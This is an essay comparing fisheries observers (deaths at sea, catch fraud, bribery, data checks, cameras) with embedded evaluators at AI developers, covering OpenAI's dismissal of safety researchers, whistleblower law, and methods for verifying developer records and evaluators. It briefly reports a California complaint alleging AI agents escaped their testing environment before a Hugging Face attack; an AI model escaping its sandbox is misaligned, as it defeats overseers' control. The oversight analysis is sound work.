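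Keith Davis, a 41-year-old American, was an experienced observer who had campaigned for observers' safety. In September 2015 he was aboard the *Victoria No. 168*, a Panamanian-flagged carrier vessel, hundreds of miles off Peru. Carrier vessels collect fish from other vessels at sea, and Davis monitored these transfers for the Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission's program. He disappeared on September 10 during a transfer from a longliner, and searchers never found him.

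The *Victoria* went to Panama, where authorities investigated with help from American agents. The investigation has produced no public explanation of his death and no known charges.

Some of his friends and fellow observers suspect that someone killed him because of something he had seen. But even an experienced observer can fall overboard, and without a body or a witness it is hard to rule out either explanation. His work gave other people a possible motive to kill him, but that isn't evidence that any of them did.

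### Eritara Aati Kaierua

More evidence survives from the second case, but the authorities have contradicted themselves about it. Eritara Aati Kaierua was a 40-year-old father of four from Kiribati. He joined the *Win Far 636*, a Taiwanese purse seiner, in Micronesia on February 13, 2020, according to RNZ (2020). Carreon's *Death at sea* quotes his last email to his family, dated February 21, in which he wrote that fish were a little scarce. In early March, someone found him dead in his cabin. Accounts differ on whether his death was reported on March 3, 4 or 5, but they may refer to reports to different authorities.

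*Grieving family desperate to trace mystery fisheries observer* (Vance, 2020) reported that the observer was lying on the floor of his locked cabin with a severe head wound and bruises on his neck. The first autopsy found that a blow had killed him, and the police opened a murder investigation on March 29. They arrested two crew members, according to RNZ's *Lives on the line for Pacific fisheries observers*.

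In mid-October, the authorities released the vessel. The family then learned that the official cause of death had changed from blunt force trauma to complications of high blood pressure. Wasuka (2020), in *Kiribati observer's family shocked over release of vessel*, quotes the observer's sister, Nikora, asking how anyone could reach that conclusion without physically examining the body.

The two findings could both be true, since a man who collapses from a stroke can hit his head as he falls. A locked cabin also makes an attack somewhat less likely, unless someone else had a key. But neither point explains the bruises on his neck, and an investigation should have been able to test both.

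The campaign group Human Rights at Sea (2021) reviewed the case for Kaierua's family, who had repeatedly complained to the authorities about the investigation. The group discussed a third pathologist's report, criticized the lack of forensic work, and objected that the vessel's lawyer got access to Kaierua's confidential information.

A related organization, Human Rights at Sea International, later released recordings from the ship's cameras. According to World Fishing's *CCTV footage raises questions over fisheries observer death*, they show Kaierua eating alone and walking through the vessel, then masked crew members moving what appears to be his body about two hours after the documented time of death. The body was moved about 24 hours after his last recorded sighting. The delay is harder to explain than the masks, which prove little because people may cover their faces to handle a body.

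The group also says that tracking data place the death in international waters and that the flag state, where the vessel was registered, never opened a formal inquiry. An official of Taiwan's Fisheries Agency had earlier told Stuff (2020) that the agency had begun its own investigation and ordered the crew to stop fishing and sail to Kiribati, and that the crew had handed over camera recordings, a photograph of the scene and the logbook. The two sides may disagree about what counts as a formal inquiry. Kaierua died aboard the vessel, but the cause is still in dispute.

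### Rules that protect observers

US law makes it an offense to assault, intimidate, sexually harass, bribe or interfere with an observer. Regulations for Alaska also forbid crews from tampering with an observer's samples or sorting the catch before the observer has sampled it. According to NOAA Fisheries, the penalties are up to six months in prison and a $130,000 fine. The law allows up to ten years in prison if the offender injures the observer or uses a dangerous weapon.

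A large maximum penalty may not deter much if punishment is unlikely. Suppose victims report 45 percent of offenses, 5 percent of reports end in a fine, and every fine is the full $130,000. The expected fine is then

0.45 × 0.05 × $130,000 = $2,925.

A skipper who could keep fishing for another week by frightening an observer might decide that this is worth the risk of a fine. Doubling the share of victims who report it would deter skippers as much as doubling the fine.

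An observer who carries a satellite device can contact the program without using the skipper's radio or email. Pacific programs are supposed to supply one along with a personal rescue beacon. An emergency button helps only if the observer has time to press it. A scheduled message twice a day would help in more cases, because the program would notice if one didn't arrive. If Kaierua really went unseen for a day, a missed message might have started a search, or at least an inquiry, several hours sooner.

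The right to refuse a vessel helps an observer only before departure. Under the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission's 2017 measure on observer protection, an observer in danger from assault, threats or harassment can ask to leave the vessel, and the flag state must make sure the vessel arranges this safely. The vessel may lose several days of fishing to reach a port, which gives the skipper a reason to stop the crew from mistreating the observer, but also to pressure the observer into staying.

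Debriefing lets observers report harassment once they are back on land, to program staff who don't work for the vessel. Under the same Pacific measure, if a debriefing suggests that a crew assaulted or harassed an observer, the program must notify the flag state, which must investigate. The Alaskan disclosure rate suggests that many victims still make no official report once they are safe, perhaps because they expect to sail with the same crew again.

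If an observer dies or goes missing, the Pacific measure requires the vessel to stop fishing, search for at least 72 hours if the observer may have gone overboard, preserve the evidence and cooperate with investigators. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea also requires a flag state to hold an inquiry when an incident of navigation involving one of its ships on the high seas kills another country's national. Taiwan isn't a party to the convention because the UN, which handles applications to join, doesn't treat it as a state.

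There is little evidence on how well these protections work. In Alaska, about a third of observers experienced harassment each year, even though harassment was illegal and the program had enforcement agents and debriefings. The figure might have been higher without these protections, but there is no comparable program without them to check against.

Kaierua's death tested the Pacific rules, most of which cover what happens after an observer is in trouble. Alfred Cook of WWF, who had campaigned for protection rules that the Commission passed in 2015, told RNZ that something needed to change if those rules had failed Kaierua. According to Taiwan, the vessel stopped fishing, went to port and handed over evidence, which was much of what the rules required. Kaierua's family still didn't get a finding they could trust, because the rules can't guarantee a competent investigation on land.

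### Pressure inside an AI developer

Embedded evaluators go home in the evening, so they are much safer than observers at sea, but they are more exposed to pressure on their careers, access and sources. Few organizations do this kind of work, and an evaluator who embarrasses a company may lose the chance of a job there. The company can also respond slowly to the next request or decline to renew the arrangement. It can discourage its staff from talking to the evaluator without changing the evaluator's formal access.

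Some protections for fisheries observers are easy to apply in AI labs. Evaluators need a phone or computer that the company doesn't administer if they want to tell their own organization about pressure from the company. Anthropic supplied the equipment that METR's team uses on Anthropic's premises, much as a skipper supplies the radio. Evaluators can withdraw from an assessment far more easily than an observer can leave a vessel, but withdrawing puts little pressure on the company unless they can say publicly why they left. Apollo Research's "meta-transparency" rights should allow it to do so at OpenAI.

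Employees who talk to evaluators have less protection. A developer can give evaluators every log they ask for and still keep them from learning about a missed warning if its staff believe they will lose their jobs for mentioning it.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety team. According to Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, the newspaper's sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization.

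Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had also asked METR to investigate the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. METR had published a detailed report in late August, about a month before the dismissals. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager.

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports what Korbak and Wang say happened. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that when she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but it didn't.

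Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. He had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI models can still be monitored. The three wrote in a joint letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

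They published the four-page letter, addressed to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, on October 8. In it, they denied communicating improperly with METR or being the source for an article in The Information about concerns over monitoring OpenAI's latest Astra model. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending METR's work or giving outside auditors much less access, and they said the company's communications about the matter were making staff afraid to speak.

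OpenAI replied the next day. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes its statement that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations. It did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident, or give its specific reasons.

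The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right. OpenAI has a real interest in stopping leaks, and employees whose job involves talking to METR aren't entitled to hand over everything. An honest investigation into one leak could have turned up unrelated violations, which would explain why Korbak and Wang heard different accusations. But a company looking for excuses to remove three people could also have accused each of something different. The timing is suspicious, but Korbak and Balesni would have been handling a lot of sensitive material during those months, so an honest mistake or a genuine breach was also more likely then.

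The most useful evidence would be the messages and the rules in force when Korbak sent them. METR could say whether he gave it anything beyond what OpenAI had agreed to share. OpenAI could show the messages to an independent reviewer without publishing them.

OpenAI named METR one of its four embedded assessors on November 16, so the researchers' worst fear, that OpenAI would stop working with METR, did not come true. Their fear of narrower access seems more justified, given Apollo's list of pre-approved employees and METR's first assessment being limited to one training run. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. There is no public evidence that the dismissals led to these limits, which may come from OpenAI's lawyers or security staff.

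The dismissals could discourage other employees even if OpenAI was right to make them, because staff can't tell which conversation broke the rules. Suppose eight engineers know about a missed warning, and each has a 30 percent chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one mentions it is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94 percent. If fear cuts each engineer's chance to 5 percent, the chance that at least one mentions it falls to 34 percent. If, in addition, only two of the eight are on a pre-approved list and the others stay silent, it falls to about 10 percent. The real chance may be lower still, because colleagues who have heard the same story about a dismissal will tend to stay silent together.

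OpenAI had faced similar complaints before. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports that in 2024 the company dismissed two other researchers with ties to its safety work, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. That June, current and former employees of leading AI companies published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprints. Its requests included an anonymous way to raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and a suitable independent organization. An embedded monitor could fill that last role, but only if employees can approach it without the company finding out. Two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, also wrote to Sam Altman to ask how OpenAI protected whistleblowers.

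### What whistleblower laws cover

Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report certain kinds of wrongdoing to certain recipients. An employee who talks to METR or Apollo will often be unprotected because the law doesn't cover reports to that recipient.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, is the most relevant law for the two companies. As enacted, it protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection applies only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

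The act protects an employee in that position who reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague in a similar role with authority to investigate, but it doesn't list outside evaluators. The act might well have covered Korbak because of his job, but telling METR something would not by itself have protected him.

An older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees in any job who report what they reasonably believe is their employer's violation of a law or regulation. It applies even if reporting is part of the employee's duties. But its list of recipients is similar and also leaves out private nonprofits. Federal laws against investor fraud protect some reports to officials and superiors, but they would rarely cover a concern about how a model behaves.

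Evaluators usually don't work for the lab they evaluate. If METR dismissed an employee for reporting a crime at OpenAI to the police, section 1102.5 could apply to METR, but it would not clearly stop OpenAI from ending that person's access. The table shows how each law, as enacted, would probably apply.

| Law | Employee who talks to an embedded monitor | Monitor who reports the developer to the authorities |
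|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI act | Not protected for telling the monitor | Not covered, unless the developer employs the monitor |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Not protected for telling the monitor | Protected from their own employer, but probably not from losing access |
| US Defend Trade Secrets Act | No immunity for telling the monitor | Immune from trade secret claims if the report is confidential and concerns a suspected violation of law |
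| EU Whistleblower Directive | Depends on whether the monitor is an official reporting channel | Can cover contractors' staff and the early ending of a contract |

The European directive comes closest to protecting a monitor, because it covers people who work for a company's contractors and treats canceling a contract as possible retaliation. But it applies to breaches of European Union law that someone learns of through work, so it may not help much with a dispute in San Francisco. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, also covered contractors.

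An employee could try to gain protection by telling the attorney general what they tell the evaluator. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that its AI agents had escaped their testing environment. An employee who knew about those signs would have a clear reason to contact the attorney general's office, and the Labor Code would probably protect the report.

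If OpenAI then dismissed the employee, and the employee showed that the report had contributed to the decision, the company would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them for legitimate reasons even without the report. But it might argue that the conversation with the evaluator was such a reason. A developer could close this gap without a new law by stating in its confidentiality policy that staff may discuss safety concerns with embedded evaluators and promising not to punish them for it. Anthropic already encourages its staff to share information with METR's team, but encouragement is weaker than a written promise that an employee could rely on in court.

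## False records and how they are caught

An observer's data can be false even when nobody has threatened the observer. A vessel's owner can misreport the catch, and a crew can remove fish from a haul before the observer samples it. Observers can also invent data, or change it because someone has bribed or frightened them. Programs need several checks, because a check that exposes a dishonest skipper may miss a dishonest observer.

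### Carlos Rafael's haddock

Carlos Rafael owned 32 New England fishing vessels and a seafood company in New Bedford, Massachusetts. From 2012 to January 2016 he misreported about 782,812 pounds of fish to NOAA, listing cod, sole and other species with strict quotas as haddock or other species with generous ones. He sold much of it to a New York wholesaler for duffel bags of cash, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Owner of One of the Nation's Largest Commercial Fishing Businesses Sentenced*.

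The agency gets two reports on each landing, one from the vessel and one from the dealer who buys the fish, so a lie in one should show up as a mismatch. But a match proves little when one person controls both reports, as Rafael did. The case database of UNODC, the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, records that he falsified both trip reports and dealer reports with help from an employee in his office.

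An observer aboard would have seen the cod, but observers sailed on only a minority of the fleet's trips. Investigators caught Rafael because he tried to sell the business. After a newspaper article about the sale appeared, tax agents posed as a broker and two Russian buyers with ties to organized crime, and recorded him describing the fraud. He pleaded guilty in March 2017. In September a judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison, fined him $200,000 and ordered him to pay $108,929 in restitution.

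Owners who don't control a dealer can find one willing to lie. The operator of the trawler *Stirs One* hid an excess catch of fluke, a flatfish, by submitting 158 false trip reports between June 2009 and December 2011 and helping a dealer submit 167 false reports to match. The Department of Justice reported that he went to prison and had to pay $603,000. NOAA Fisheries' *New Jersey Captain and Seafood Buyer Found Guilty* (2026) describes a captain who hid extra scallops in a secret compartment and a dealer who conspired with him to sell them. Fish can also disappear from the records before reaching the dock. NOAA Fisheries' *South Carolina Fisherman Convicted for Falsifying Catch Records* (2025) describes a case in which a crew illegally transferred fish between vessels and a fisherman got more than a year in jail.

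### Halibut the observer never saw

Trawlers fishing for other groundfish off Alaska are not allowed to keep halibut. NMFS uses observers' samples to estimate how much halibut the trawlers catch anyway, and closes the fishery when the total reaches a limit. A crew that removes halibut before the observer takes a sample can therefore keep fishing longer.

In 1999 an observer reported that the crew of the trawler *Unimak* was doing this, according to the National Marine Fisheries Service's *Quarterly Report* (2003). In November 2004 the captain and first mate pleaded guilty to filing false catch reports. A judge sentenced each to four months in prison, a $25,000 fine and $25,000 in restitution, and barred them from the industry for a year. They also had to write an article for a fishing journal explaining their crime, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Commercial Fishing Captains Sentenced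 to Jail, Fines, Loss of Occupation* (2004). Two months later the company paid another $500,000 in fines and restitution.

The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Commercial Fishing Company Pleads Guilty* (2005) lists three ways to bias the sample. Crews can take halibut off the deck or out of the holding tanks before the catch reaches the observer, pick them off the conveyor belt, or mix the contents of several nets. A similar case against the *Rebecca Irene* began with a proposed penalty of $360,000 (NOAA Office for Law Enforcement, 2002) and ended with a $240,000 penalty and a 60-day suspension of the vessel's groundfish permit.

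If the crew removes 300 of the 400 kilograms of halibut in a 20-tonne haul, an observer who then samples the rest perfectly will estimate about 100 kilograms. A larger sample wouldn't help. The observer has to see the whole haul before anyone touches it, or at least notice that someone has removed fish.

Businesses on shore can interfere too. *Enforcement Actions* (2017), a weekly bulletin, reports that an Alaskan fish processor sent boats carrying observers to unload onto tenders (vessels that ferry fish to the plant), where nobody could sample the catch.

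### Invented trips

Between October 2001 and February 2002, a NOAA observer falsified data for 59 sampling trips that he was paid for but never took, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Former NOAA Fishery Observer Sentenced to Five Years Probation* (2006). After a three-year investigation, he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor, taking public money he wasn't entitled to, and was sentenced to five years' probation and $29,541 in restitution, or about $500 per trip. The charge was for taking the wages, but false data can do more harm than that if scientists use it to set a quota.

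Poor work is harder to spot than invented trips, and probably more common. In Alaska, one observer on a longliner counted the hooks less often than the required twice a week, even after a warning. The program needed the counts to estimate the total catch, so its estimate for the whole cruise was unreliable, and it withdrew her certification. In another Alaskan case, which the National Marine Fisheries Service described in 2003, a vessel's staff found a letter in which the observer described sampling while drunk and having a sexual relationship with a crew member. She admitted both.

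### Bribes

Good public evidence about observers who take bribes is scarce. WCPFC's *Observers & Corruption* (2014) found no evidence of a widespread problem in the western and central Pacific. But it reported that countries had rarely taken action against a corrupt observer and that the usual punishment was only dismissal, so most cases would leave little trace in court records.

In the best-documented case, the bribe failed. In 2009 the *American Triumph*, a US purse seiner, fished around floating objects, where tuna gather and are easy to catch, during a two-month ban on the practice. The fishing master gave the observer $440. The observer handed in the money after the trip and later received a $2,000 award for reporting it, according to Courthouse News. The San Diego Reader's *Fines upheld on local tuna boats* reports that the owners called it "happy money" that the fishing master gave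 crew members for luck. In *Black v. Pritzker* (2015), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected that explanation and upheld a civil penalty of $562,068 for seven fishing violations, though nobody was on trial for bribery.

Bribes are small compared with the value of the catch. WCPFC cites reports of observers being offered $1,000 to $6,000 to ignore an illegal net set that might bring in 100 tons of tuna, worth up to $200,000. It suggests paying observers more, bringing criminal charges against those who take bribes, and rewarding those who report them. A reward can tempt an observer to invent a bribe, especially if the reward is paid only after a conviction. Sending a message ashore on the day of the offer would make the report more credible, and WCPFC describes tablets that let observers discreetly report pressure from the crew.

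WCPFC also suggests putting two observers aboard during closures, preferably from different programs. If each has a 70 percent chance of refusing a bribe and they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 91 percent. Colleagues who expect to work together for years are less likely to decide independently. WCPFC's proposed penalties also cover observers who demand money from captains by threatening to report violations that never happened.

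### How programs check the data

A debriefing can begin with software that looks for impossible entries, such as a haul that ended before it began or a position on dry land. It can also compare lengths with weights. Fish of one species roughly follow the rule

weight = a × length^b,

where b is usually close to 3. With a = 0.01 and b = 3, a 50-centimeter cod should weigh about 1,250 grams. If the observer entered 12,500, the likely explanation is an extra zero.

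The debriefer then asks how the observer chose the samples and compares the forms with the notes made on deck. An observer who invented a haul may struggle to explain why the sample was smaller than usual or where the crew was standing. If the observer used the wrong method, they will often describe it openly, and the debriefer can then decide whether to correct the figures, mark them as unreliable or delete them.

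Next, a program can compare the observer's data with records the observer didn't make. If an observer estimated that the crew kept four tonnes of cod and the dealer reported half a tonne, one of the figures is wrong or someone sold cod elsewhere. A program can also check whether a vessel lands much less cod when no observer is aboard. If NOAA had compared Rafael's trips this way, it might have found suspiciously large amounts of haddock on the unobserved ones, although crews can have honest reasons for fishing differently.

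Satellite tracks can show whether a vessel sailed and whether its route matches the logbook. Slow, steady movement often means that it was towing a net. In 2003, tracking showed that the *Chelsea K* had trawled three times in protected sea lion habitat off Alaska, and the government sought a $39,600 penalty. A track showing that the vessel never left port is about the strongest evidence possible that a trip was invented. If the vessel did sail, the captain can say whether an observer was aboard.

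Programs can also compare observers with each other. Here are invented figures for halibut as a share of the catch on two trawlers fishing in the same area and season.

| | Vessel A | Vessel B |
|---|---|---|
| Observer 1 | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| Observer 2 | 0.5% | 2.8% |

Both observers found little halibut on vessel A, so its crew may be removing halibut before sampling. If observer 1 had found little on both vessels and observer 2 had found plenty on both, the program should question observer 1's records instead. The program can make this comparison only if it moves observers between vessels. If observer 1 had always sailed on vessel A, nobody could tell whether the low count came from a dishonest crew or a careless observer.

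Other tests look for numbers that a person made up. The last digits of real fish lengths, in millimeters, should be spread fairly evenly from 0 to 9. Out of 500 lengths, about 50 should end in each digit. If 100 end in 0, another 100 end in 5, and the remaining 300 are spread evenly over the other digits, then

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected = 125.

Chance alone would produce a value above 17 only about 5 percent of the time. But an honest observer measuring wriggling fish on a rolling deck may also round to the nearest 5, so this result is a reason to ask questions, not proof of fraud. Large programs will also get false alarms, since a test that wrongly flags 1 percent of honest observers would flag about four of Alaska's 350 to 400 every year.

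Such checks are worth having even in a program that trusts its staff. Panelists at the 4th International Fisheries Observer Conference called bias a common problem, whether vessels or observers introduced it (Kennelly and McVea, 2005).

### Logbooks under watch

Burns and Kerr's work on New Zealand's ling fishery suggested that skippers keep more honest logbooks when someone can check them. Some of the clearest figures come from Greenland, where skippers must record what they throw back from each haul. Snyder and Erbaugh (2020), in *Fishery observers address arctic fishery discards*, studied about 130,000 hauls by 213 vessels between 2012 and 2018. They compared hauls with and without an observer aboard, matched by vessel, license owner, gear, main species, area and year. Skippers reported 36 to 39 kilograms more discards per haul when an observer was aboard. The gap was largest in the cod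 fishery.

Without the matching, the estimate would have been 6.5 to 8.8 kilograms higher, which suggests a small deployment effect. If the matched figure applied to all of the roughly 100,000 unobserved hauls, skippers would have left about 3,700 tonnes of discards out of their logbooks in less than six and a half years. This total is rough because the unobserved hauls without a match may have differed.

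Observers could both make skippers report more honestly and deter them from discarding, although Snyder and Erbaugh conclude that only the first is true. If a crew discards 20 kilograms less when watched and still reports 37 kilograms more, it must leave at least 57 kilograms of discards out of its reports when unwatched. The study measures only the net change in reported discards, so the real under-reporting may be worse than its figures.

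Cameras can put similar pressure on every trip. *The role of electronic monitoring* (Noriega, Larcombe and Emery, 2017) describes a system of cameras, gear sensors and satellite positioning that records automatically and prevents manual input or manipulation. Reviewers ashore watch some of the recordings and compare them with the logbook.

Australia introduced such a system in several fisheries in July 2015. In *Changes in logbook reporting by commercial fishers*, Emery, Noriega and colleagues (2019) compared logbooks from the system's first two years with those from the previous six. They studied two fisheries, a longline fishery for tuna and billfish and one that uses gillnets, hooks and traps. For each, they measured the catch and discards skippers reported for a given amount of fishing. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Electronic Monitoring on Fishing Vessels Improves Self-Reporting* (2019) summarizes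 the result as less misreporting and more accurate logbooks.

A comparison over time can't rule out other causes. Reported discards may rise because skippers become more honest or because more unwanted fish enter the area. *Measuring congruence between electronic monitoring and logbook data*, by the same team, compares logbooks with the recordings themselves, so it doesn't depend on conditions staying the same from year to year. Early figures from New Zealand's camera program have since shown that skippers reported almost 50 percent more discarded fish and more than three times as many albatross captures once their vessels had cameras.

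### What cameras miss and what they cost

A camera records only what happens in front of it, so it can miss a crew member dropping a fish over the far rail, whereas an observer can walk over and look. Salt spray or fish slime can also cover the lens. People reviewing the footage may not be able to tell similar species apart or judge a fish's weight, and they can't remove its ear bones. But a camera doesn't need sleep and can't be bribed.

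The crew can still try to bribe the reviewer or damage the equipment. AFMA, Australia's fisheries regulator, gives vessels written instructions on exchanging the drives that hold their recordings, which means crews handle evidence that might incriminate them. Encryption can prevent them from editing a recording undetected, but it can't recover the recordings on a lost drive. The regulator needs to treat missing recordings as a possible violation, or skippers will learn that losing a drive gets them in less trouble than explaining what it recorded.

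Snyder and Erbaugh say cameras are expensive and need a lot of computing power, partly because people often still have to review the footage. If a longliner makes 100 ten-hour hauls a year, its cameras record 1,000 hours of hauling. At four times normal speed, a reviewer needs 250 hours to watch everything, or 25 hours to watch a random tenth. Reviewing a tenth may be enough to deter skippers from falsifying their logbooks if they don't know which tenth will be checked, but it will miss most rare events.

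Cameras are also unpopular with some skippers. A vessel is the crew's home as well as their workplace, and recordings can capture an argument or someone getting changed. They can also reveal fishing methods that a skipper wants to keep from competitors. AFMA has published a privacy impact assessment of its program. A regulator can reduce the intrusion by pointing cameras only at the working deck, recording only while the gear is in use, and deleting footage after a fixed period. Each of these measures gives a crew a place or time to hide fish, so the regulator has to weigh privacy against that risk.

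### Checking a developer's records

Evaluators inside an AI company face the problem of Rafael's two reports. If the same team writes a monitoring log and the risk report that summarizes it, the two will agree whether or not they are true. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) divide audits into four levels of assurance by how much the auditor takes on trust. At the lowest level, which they considered the best existing practice in January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out material deception, but Brundage and colleagues judged the top two levels not yet feasible. Their co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who stand to gain from more auditing but know its limits well.

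Embedding has increased access since then, but it doesn't by itself make the records reliable. The best check depends on the type of record.

| Record | Possible check | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring alerts and access logs | Make later changes detectable | Entries that were false or missing from the start |
| Benchmark scores | Repeat a random selection | Tests the company never listed |
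| Training logs | Repeat a short stretch of training | Problems in other stretches |
| Internal chats and code changes | Choose samples from the full list | Activity outside the logged systems |
| Staff surveys | Have evaluators collect the answers | Staff who misjudge their own work |
| Decisions made in meetings | Interviews and signed statements | Whatever everyone present leaves out |

Logs can be made tamper-evident with a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Any change to the file produces a different code, and with a good method nobody can find a second file that gives the same one. A company can chain its entries together by calculating each code from the new entry and the previous code:

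codeₙ = H(codeₙ₋₁, entryₙ).

Each evening the company sends the latest code to the evaluators. If someone rewrites a March entry in June, every later code changes and no longer matches the evaluators' copies. The codes don't reveal the entries' contents, so the company can't object that sharing the codes would expose its secrets.

This method wouldn't have stopped Rafael, whose reports were false when he wrote them. It is useful against a company that keeps honest records but wants to change them after an incident. To find entries that someone falsified or left out at the time, evaluators need a record from outside the company, such as a cloud provider's bills if the company rents its chips.

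Test results are easier to check because evaluators can repeat the tests. Anthropic gave METR 212 benchmark scores for Claude Mythos 5.1. If 15 of them were wrong and evaluators repeated 20 of the tests at random, they would have a 79 percent chance of repeating at least one of the 15. If only one score were wrong, the chance would be 9 percent. Evaluators would also need the hash of the model's weights to be sure they were testing the same model the company had tested. Models don't give identical answers every time, so evaluators should decide beforehand how large a difference counts as a discrepancy.

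Nobody is going to repeat a training run that took months, but evaluators could pick two neighboring checkpoints at random, have the company repeat the training between them while they watch, and see whether the result is close to the later stored checkpoint. If a run has 200 checkpoints, this takes about half a percent of the original computing. The match won't be exact because of small differences in how chips do arithmetic, and it will be looser in reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own training data.

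An AI company can also do what the *Unimak*'s crew did, by removing confidential chats from a log before evaluators sample it. Even a perfectly drawn sample may then miss the worst episodes. Evaluators should first draw the sample from a complete list of chat numbers, and only then let the company withhold sampled chats, with a reason for each. They could then report that the company had withheld, say, three chats out of 100.

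### What a signed statement adds

Some claims are hard to verify by sampling, such as a claim that the company has listed every large training run or told the evaluators about every serious incident. Such a claim can be false even if a named executive signs a formal attestation to it. Fishermen vouch for their trip reports, yet the operator of the *Stirs One* submitted 158 false ones.

An executive who may have to answer for an attestation will usually ask staff to confirm it first, and someone may then remember a run that the list left out. An attestation also replaces a vague impression with a specific claim that can be false. Prosecutors could charge Rafael with falsifying federal records because he had a duty to file accurate ones. Without that duty, his recorded boasts would have been less useful to them.

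California's frontier AI act already forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban isn't limited to public statements, so it may cover what a company tells an evaluator. A precise statement would make the exception harder to claim. "We have shared all relevant information" is almost impossible to disprove, because the company decides what is relevant. But a single cloud bill could disprove "This list contains every training run that used more than a stated amount of computing between July 1 and September 30." Evaluators could refuse to publish without a statement that precise.

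### Checking the evaluators

Evaluators can make the same mistakes as observers. They may run a test on the wrong checkpoint, misread a log, or have an AI model summarize thousands of transcripts without checking the summaries for invented details. They also have reasons to exaggerate, since an alarming finding will get more attention than no finding. An evaluator who hopes to work at the company may instead prefer to find nothing. Readers would have trouble detecting a fabrication because confidentiality prevents them from seeing the evidence.

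METR, Apollo and Transluce could each adopt something like a fisheries debriefing. A colleague who wasn't on the team would choose some findings at random, ask for the original transcripts, and try to reach the same conclusions from them. If the evidence has to stay on the company's computers, the colleague would need access too. An evaluator who can't produce the transcript behind a finding should withdraw the finding.

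Two evaluators could also label the same material without seeing each other's answers. If each reads 200 transcripts and flags 20 as deceptive, but they flag only ten in common, they agree on 180 of the 200, or 90 percent. That sounds better than it is, because two people flagging a tenth of the transcripts at random would agree on 82 percent. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

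κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. A value of 0.44 is low enough that the evaluators need a clearer definition of deception before they publish a rate. Comparing evaluators from different organizations is particularly useful, because colleagues may share the same blind spots. Apollo and METR will both be working at OpenAI, so they could make this comparison there if their agreements allow it.

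The company is another check on evaluators, as the crew in Alaska was when it exposed the observer who drank. Because it knows its own systems, it will notice many errors that an outsider wouldn't. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured chance to correct factual mistakes without letting them influence the conclusions. Evaluators could do this by keeping every draft and logging each correction with the evidence for it. Companies have little reason to point out errors in their favor, though, so someone else has to look for those.

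Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the body that oversees financial auditors in the United States, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. For now, each evaluator's own organization has to investigate misconduct. If it finds that someone fabricated a result, it should recheck everything that person worked on, at every company, and publish what it finds. METR works at Anthropic and OpenAI, so one dishonest analyst could have corrupted its findings about both.

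## Who chooses, pays and can dismiss the monitor

Capture happens when a monitor comes to serve the interests of the party it watches. It can happen without anyone offering a bribe or breaking a rule. A captured observer might record every fish correctly but keep giving the skipper the benefit of the doubt about possible violations. A debriefing could easily miss this, because each judgment can look reasonable by itself.

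Money is the most obvious cause. An observer company paid by vessel owners has a reason to send them observers who don't cause trouble. Someone the watched company has never paid can also have a reason to avoid causing trouble if they hope to work there later. For example, an evaluator at a nonprofit may want a job at an AI lab, which would probably pay much more.

Friendship can also weaken a monitor's independence. An observer who has eaten with a crew for two months may not want to get the skipper fined. Dependence on access affects the monitor's whole organization. METR, for example, can't study Anthropic's unreleased models without Anthropic's consent, however generous its donors are. A shared outlook is the hardest cause to detect. If evaluators and a lab's researchers read the same papers and worry about the same risks, they will tend to overlook the same things without feeling any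 pressure. But much of that outlook is expertise that evaluators need in order to know where to look.

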